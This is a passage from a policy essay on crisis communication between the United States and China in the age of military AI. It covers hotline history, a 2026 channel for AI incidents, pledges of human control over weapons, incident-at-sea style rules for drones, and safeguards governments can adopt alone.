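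Hotlines between the United States and China have a worse record. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take his calls. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and said a few days later that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

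Neither silence was caused by faulty equipment. American officials tend to see hotlines as a safety measure that they need most when relations are bad. Chinese officials have often treated contact as something that depends on good relations, and they cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Some in China have also compared hotlines to a seat belt for a reckless driver, because American ships and aircraft could operate near China with less fear of the consequences. And a Chinese officer may have no authority to say anything until the country's leaders have decided what happened. This last reason is a problem for the theory of crisis management, because the officer's silence follows from George's principle that the head of government should control every step.

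Contact has since recovered. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and that the two armed forces reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air later that month. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends making contact routine before an emergency. Officers who have met are more likely to answer one another, but a political order can still end contact abruptly, as happened in 2022 after years of such meetings.

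Hotlines between other rivals also depend on politics. The direct line between the Indian and Pakistani heads of military operations helped end the fighting of May 2025, when both governments were ready to stop. In April 2023, North Korea stopped answering South Korea's daily calls.

### The channel for AI incidents

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed an AI channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that he wanted each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The Chinese account of the meeting did not address the proposal, but both governments had agreed to it by the end of Xi Jinping's state visit five days later.

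Their announcements are each a few sentences long. The American one appeared in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers instead to AI-related incidents. When asked about the new name, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

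The difference in names is probably harmless. However, many researchers use "superintelligence" only for future systems far more capable than people, and an officer who read the American text that way would report nothing. The lack of a definition of an incident matters more, and neither announcement includes Bessent's threshold of a national security event. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

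The events of 2026 show why it matters which incidents qualify for the channel. If an American company's agents entered a Chinese naval network, that would clearly qualify. The false report about the Chinese ship is a harder case, because nothing had yet happened to China and a call would have revealed that Washington was using secret intercepts. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would not have qualified, because Australia is not a party. A narrow definition would leave out early warnings, while a broad one would encourage each side to use the channel for complaints about spying and copied models.

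Neither government has publicly said who answers. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who set up the dialogue that goes with the channel, are both economic officials. In the United States, responsibility for AI in national security is divided among the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon, while China handles military AI within its arms-control structure, according to BOL News. In the fuel network example, whoever answers a call about AI agents would have to get the message to the commanders who are raising the fleet's alert level. If the wrong office answers, the channel could be as slow as the Australian mailbox.

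A channel would be most useful if a government used it before the other side complained. Suppose Beijing finds the intruders and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Washington sent them. Suppose also that an innocent government would have sent a warning first 30 per cent of the time, and a guilty one only 3 per cent, because it wants the operation to stay hidden. A warning would then lower Beijing's estimate from 80 per cent to about 29. A denial after the complaint would hardly change it. But if guilty governments learned to send false warnings, say 15 per cent of the time, a warning would lower the estimate only to 67 per cent. A government also can't send a warning until somebody knows about the intrusion, and in July OpenAI needed nine days to find out.

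The channel's status is unclear. Bessent said in a November speech that the dialogue would cover how each side tests advanced models before release and how people stay in command, with no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In early December neither government had announced whether the incident line was working, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. Trump and Xi could take it further at the G20 summit in Miami later that month, where they were expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

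### Promises to keep people in control

A promise of human control is meant to stop machines from committing the gravest acts, whereas a communication channel helps leaders explain an act that has already happened. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though no crisis has tested that promise. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, called the commitment an important point of agreement but noted signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

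After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent described a broader understanding. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions from one television interview: that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. Taken literally, the first version would restrict every air-defence battery in automatic mode, while the last would allow most of what both armed forces are building.

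The Chinese account is much less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He was speaking about AI in general, and the account does not mention military decisions. It presents the remark as Xi's own view, not as an agreement between the two leaders. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements issued after the talks included the understanding. The two leaders' declaration with Vladimir Putin the same day does not mention AI either, so Russia has made no such promise.

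Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately, since leaders sometimes agree in private to things neither wants in print, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over the American missiles in Turkey. Outsiders could check that deal because the missiles' removal was visible, but they cannot see whether a person controls a weapon.

Human control is hard to verify because it depends on software settings, time and authority. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the rule for when its crew may refuse an order. A foreign inspector could watch an officer press a button without learning whether the officer had 20 seconds or 20 minutes to decide, what information the screen had left out, or what happened to the last officer who refused an order. Engineers could also change the settings after the inspector left, as they could with a drone's rules for opening fire.

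An opponent can sometimes tell from a system's behaviour that a promise to keep humans in charge has been broken, but can never confirm that it has been kept. If a network strikes back at an intruder within a fifth of a second, no person approved that strike. A slower strike could still be automated, because a program can wait a minute before it fires. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anybody would monitor compliance, or which operations count as major.

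The promises still have some value at home, because an American or Chinese officer who objects to an automatic system can now cite the president. They would be more useful if governments wrote down what the promises require, so *Averting AI Armageddon*, a 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security, an American policy institute, recommends criteria for exactly how and when people should take part in every nuclear-related process. The report also identifies a separate risk, that an AI system could become a single point of failure. A state could keep a person at the final step and still depend on one warning system. Many governments could make such promises together because promises need no shared equipment, but each new signatory is another government whose compliance nobody can check.

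### Rules for encounters

Rules of conduct are easier to check because they govern what opponents can see. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, aimed guns at one another and sometimes collided. An American destroyer, the *Walker*, hit Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions, and refrain from simulating attacks or shining searchlights into the other ship's bridge. It did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they sailed. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

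Dangerous encounters became less common after the agreement. In October 1973, when another Arab–Israeli war brought large Soviet and American fleets together in the eastern Mediterranean, Soviet captains rehearsed attacks on American carriers, but the fleets did not clash. The agreement could not prevent collisions that were ordered deliberately. In February 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, a mild way to protest against their presence in waters that Moscow claimed.

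Britain signed its own version of the agreement with Moscow in 1986, and several other NATO allies did the same. Six navies would need 15 such agreements to cover every pair, perhaps with 15 slightly different sets of signals. In 2014, 21 countries around the Pacific, including the United States and China, adopted a simpler arrangement, a single voluntary code for naval ships that meet unexpectedly. The code does not cover their coastguards, which are behind many of the confrontations in the South China Sea.

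The rules for preventing incidents at sea fit uncrewed craft badly. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines while its mother ship was close by, and returned it five days later. The crew would probably not have seized a crewed submarine. In their 2021 CNAS paper *AI and International Stability*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous craft, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement.

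Such an agreement could require a craft to broadcast that no person is steering it, keep a fixed distance from other vessels, and withdraw and report if fired upon. In the earlier model of automatic exchanges, four actors with a response strength of 0.4 escalate by a factor of 1.2 a round. If the withdrawal rule lowered the response strength to 0.3, the factor would be 0.9 and the exchange would fade, so the rule would not need to work every time. Software also follows a written rule more consistently than captains do.

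A captain who knows that a drone must retreat can abuse the rule by steering at the drone to push it out of any stretch of sea. A faulty rule would also affect every drone in the fleet at once, whereas a reckless captain commands only one ship. It is also harder to tell who is responsible for an incident, because a third party could broadcast a false identity. The yearly meetings may therefore matter more than the rules, because two navies could use them to compare logs and decide whether a fault or an order was to blame.

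In September 2026, two members of a dialogue that the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019 published proposals for rules about cyberattacks. According to The Jerusalem Post, Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only people to have the authority to start AI-enabled attacks on the other country's nuclear command and control or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems by itself. He also proposes protecting energy, finance and health care, setting up a military hotline for AI incidents, and agreeing on a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two sides could use the term for very different amounts of automation.

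A useful test of all these texts is how they apply to programs that automatically strike back at an intruder's network, the most plausible way for two machines to start a conflict.

| Text or proposal | What people must control | Would it forbid the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Bessent's broadest version, 2026 | Any military decision that AI makes | Yes |
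| Bessent's narrower versions, 2026 | Major military actions or operations | Probably not, since each strike is small |
| Xi, as Xinhua reported him, 2026 | AI in general | Unclear |
| Sisson | Starting attacks on nuclear command or strategic infrastructure | Yes, if the network is one of these |
| Jiang | Nuclear use and attacks on nuclear command systems, with other sectors protected | Yes, if the network is protected |

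Limits on "major" acts would not cover an automated exchange made up entirely of minor ones. Sisson's and Jiang's proposals avoid this problem by protecting particular targets from attacks of any size. But a program that traces an intruder to a server may have no data showing that the server also supports a nuclear warning system. These protections would therefore work only if states told each other which networks to avoid, and few would want to give a rival that list.

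BOL News reports that neither government has formally adopted the proposals. The United States worries that broad limits would help China, and Beijing sees some American technology restrictions as attempts to preserve dominance. The record of earlier promises is also discouraging. In 2015, UN member states, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. In 2024, American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding inside American energy, water and transport networks to prepare for a conflict, but Beijing denied the accusation.

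### Designs for more than two governments

Wheeler and Williams propose reviving and expanding the system of risk reduction centres, with a new channel for the United States, Russia and China, partly to relieve the pressure that AI advice puts on leaders. Parts of such a system already exist. Washington and Moscow have notified each other of ballistic missile launches since 1988, and in 2009 Moscow and Beijing agreed to do the same. Arrangements between Washington and Beijing are weaker, although China did notify the United States of a missile test over the Pacific in September 2024.

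A shared desk that sent the same notice to Washington, Moscow and Beijing would ease the problem of addressing several audiences. If the United States dispersed its bombers during a crisis in Europe, Moscow and Beijing would receive the same explanation at the same time, and neither would have to wonder what the other had heard. Washington would lose the freedom to tell them different things, which it may value. A shared desk would also be less suited to secret concessions, so leaders would still need private lines. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy could hardly have offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey on a network that Turkey could read.

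A shared network also scales better than separate lines. Connecting every pair of the nine nuclear-armed states takes 36 lines, while connecting each state to one network takes nine. The Institute for Security and Technology, the American organisation that published Kelly and colleagues' article, is developing a resilient global network of this kind, called CATALINK. Building the network is easier than persuading all nine states to join, and if India joined but Pakistan did not, the network could worsen tensions between them.

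Chatham House, the British policy institute, recommends preparing for the period after a shock, when governments agree to things they would have refused a month earlier. It cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a family of gases used in refrigeration. American officials had a draft ready years before other governments were willing to sign. Diplomats could likewise draft agreements on AI incidents now, in separable parts, and leave the arguments about enforcement for later. Without waiting for a treaty, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis procedures to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write a protocol for incidents that cross borders.

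The approach suits regulation better than armed crises. The ozone negotiators had years to work and faced no military threat. Chatham House itself expects large, consensus-based forums to be too slow for an emergency, and wants them to prepare a common language that diplomats can then use in private. It also proposes teams of technical experts who could help diagnose an incident, starting with allied countries because they already share intelligence. Allied teams would be the easiest to set up, but in the Taiwan example Beijing would give little weight to a finding by America's allies. A team with members from states that neither side counts as an ally would be more credible, though it would take longer to assemble.

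Agreed pauses are the only arrangement aimed directly at the speed of machines. A five-second trading halt stopped the market crash of 2010, but rival armed forces have no equivalent of a stock exchange to impose one. Governments could instead agree in advance on a signal, after which each would switch its automatic cyber defences from striking back to only blocking intruders for perhaps half an hour. Because they could all keep defending themselves, they would have much less reason to fear being the first to halt. Each government could also check its own logs to see whether the attacks had stopped.

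More parties make a pause less reliable. If each government's systems obey the signal 95 per cent of the time, all of them obey it 90 per cent of the time with two governments and 74 per cent with six. An outsider could also attack during the pause and make it look as if one of the parties had broken it. No armed forces are known to have tried such an arrangement. In the nearest human equivalent, India and Pakistan agreed a truce in May 2025 that began 85 minutes later and survived some early violations. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the November talks, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chatham House expects binding global agreements on escalation through autonomous systems to be decades away at best. A pause between two or three governments would be a much smaller commitment than either.

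### What one government can do alone

A government could put safeguards in place within months if they need nobody else's consent. The cheapest of these is a label that records where each claim came from and whether a person or a model drew the conclusion. It would have warned the commanders planning to board the Chinese ship, and it would show a president when three alarming reports rest on one informant.

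Labels fail when somebody leaves them out of a summary. They would be more reliable if software attached them to the claim itself and carried them into every later document. If an agency withdrew a source, the software could also notify everybody who had relied on it. This did not happen with the fabricator behind Colin Powell's speech on Iraq.

Requiring a human check before any use of force is a stronger safeguard, but it takes more labour. The check is worth having only if a second person looks at the original evidence, has the authority to say no and has not spent the day preparing the attack. An ordinary check stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, though very late. In a war, the check would take a lot of labour. Ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts, whereas 20 seconds each would take under six hours. But an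 army could staff the check with a small part of the labour that Maven reportedly saves in targeting. In a crisis short of war, leaders face only a handful of such decisions, so the check would take very little labour.

Independent second opinions help catch errors that spread from a shared source. Asking another company's model helps only a little, because large models tend to make the same mistakes. It is better to keep a small group of analysts who work from the original material without AI and report separately. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, American officials had a separate team challenge the CIA's case, and its doubts gave Obama a truer picture of how uncertain the evidence was. Such a group needs protection from budget cuts, because in most years it will seem to be a slower way of doing what AI already does.

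Any number of states can adopt these measures, because each can do so without the others. However, opponents cannot see them. Careful American checks benefit China by making a mistaken attack less likely, but they do not reassure China if it does not know about them. A government can describe its procedures publicly, but a rival may discount the description. The measures also slow decisions, so defence ministries that consider slowness the greater danger will be reluctant to adopt them.

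### Preventing crises or managing them

People who distrust crisis arrangements have good reasons. A leader who relies on a hotline may take risks and then find that nobody answers. Hotlines can also carry threats, as Kosygin's messages did. Arrangements between the great powers also leave out the places where their crises start. Beijing cut its official line with Taipei in 2016, so Taiwan would depend on Washington to tell it about any US–China exchange over its future. Australia was the victim of one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 but is not part of the channel for AI incidents.

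On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for crisis hotlines and incident reporting between the West and China (*UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril*, 2026). She also asked AI developers everywhere to "keep a human at the decision point" (Wickham, *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*). Her proposal could lead to a wider channel or to another set of separate lines. More separate lines would make it more likely that two governments receive different accounts of the same event.

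Wheeler and Williams would put prevention first. Two of their principles for it are never to corner a nuclear-armed adversary and to strengthen each side's confidence that the other will hold back from using nuclear weapons. The first of these applies George's idea of leaving an opponent a way out before the crisis begins.

Arithmetic alone favours neither preventing crises nor managing them. Suppose ten serious crises happen in a decade and each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a major war. The chance of at least one such war is about 18 per cent. Preventing half of the crises lowers it to about 10 per cent, and so does halving the danger in each. Doing both lowers it to about 5 per cent. The seat-belt objection is that hotlines and rules could make leaders bolder. If they halved the danger of each crisis, the number of crises would have to more than double before the arrangements did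 harm overall. They might do harm sooner if leaders badly overrated them, for example by trusting a promise of human control that the other side had quietly stopped keeping.

The argument for prevention is that it takes place when there is plenty of time, whereas every arrangement that needs a person to call, check or decide becomes weaker as machines and missiles leave people less of it. But prevention only works if somebody settles or shelves the underlying dispute. China will not give up its claim to Taiwan for the sake of crisis stability, and Ukraine cannot prevent a crisis with a neighbour that has already invaded it. Governments will still need channels and rules for such disputes, even if they prefer prevention.

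The same people often work on both preventing crises and managing them. A duty officer who sends a routine notice of a missile test helps prevent a crisis and also keeps open the line that a president may need during one. When two navies hold their annual meeting, they settle the previous year's near-collision and their admirals learn whom to call. For AI incidents, the equivalent would be for governments to report small, embarrassing failures through the new channel in calm periods, so that a warning sent as two fleets approached each other would not be the first Beijing had received.
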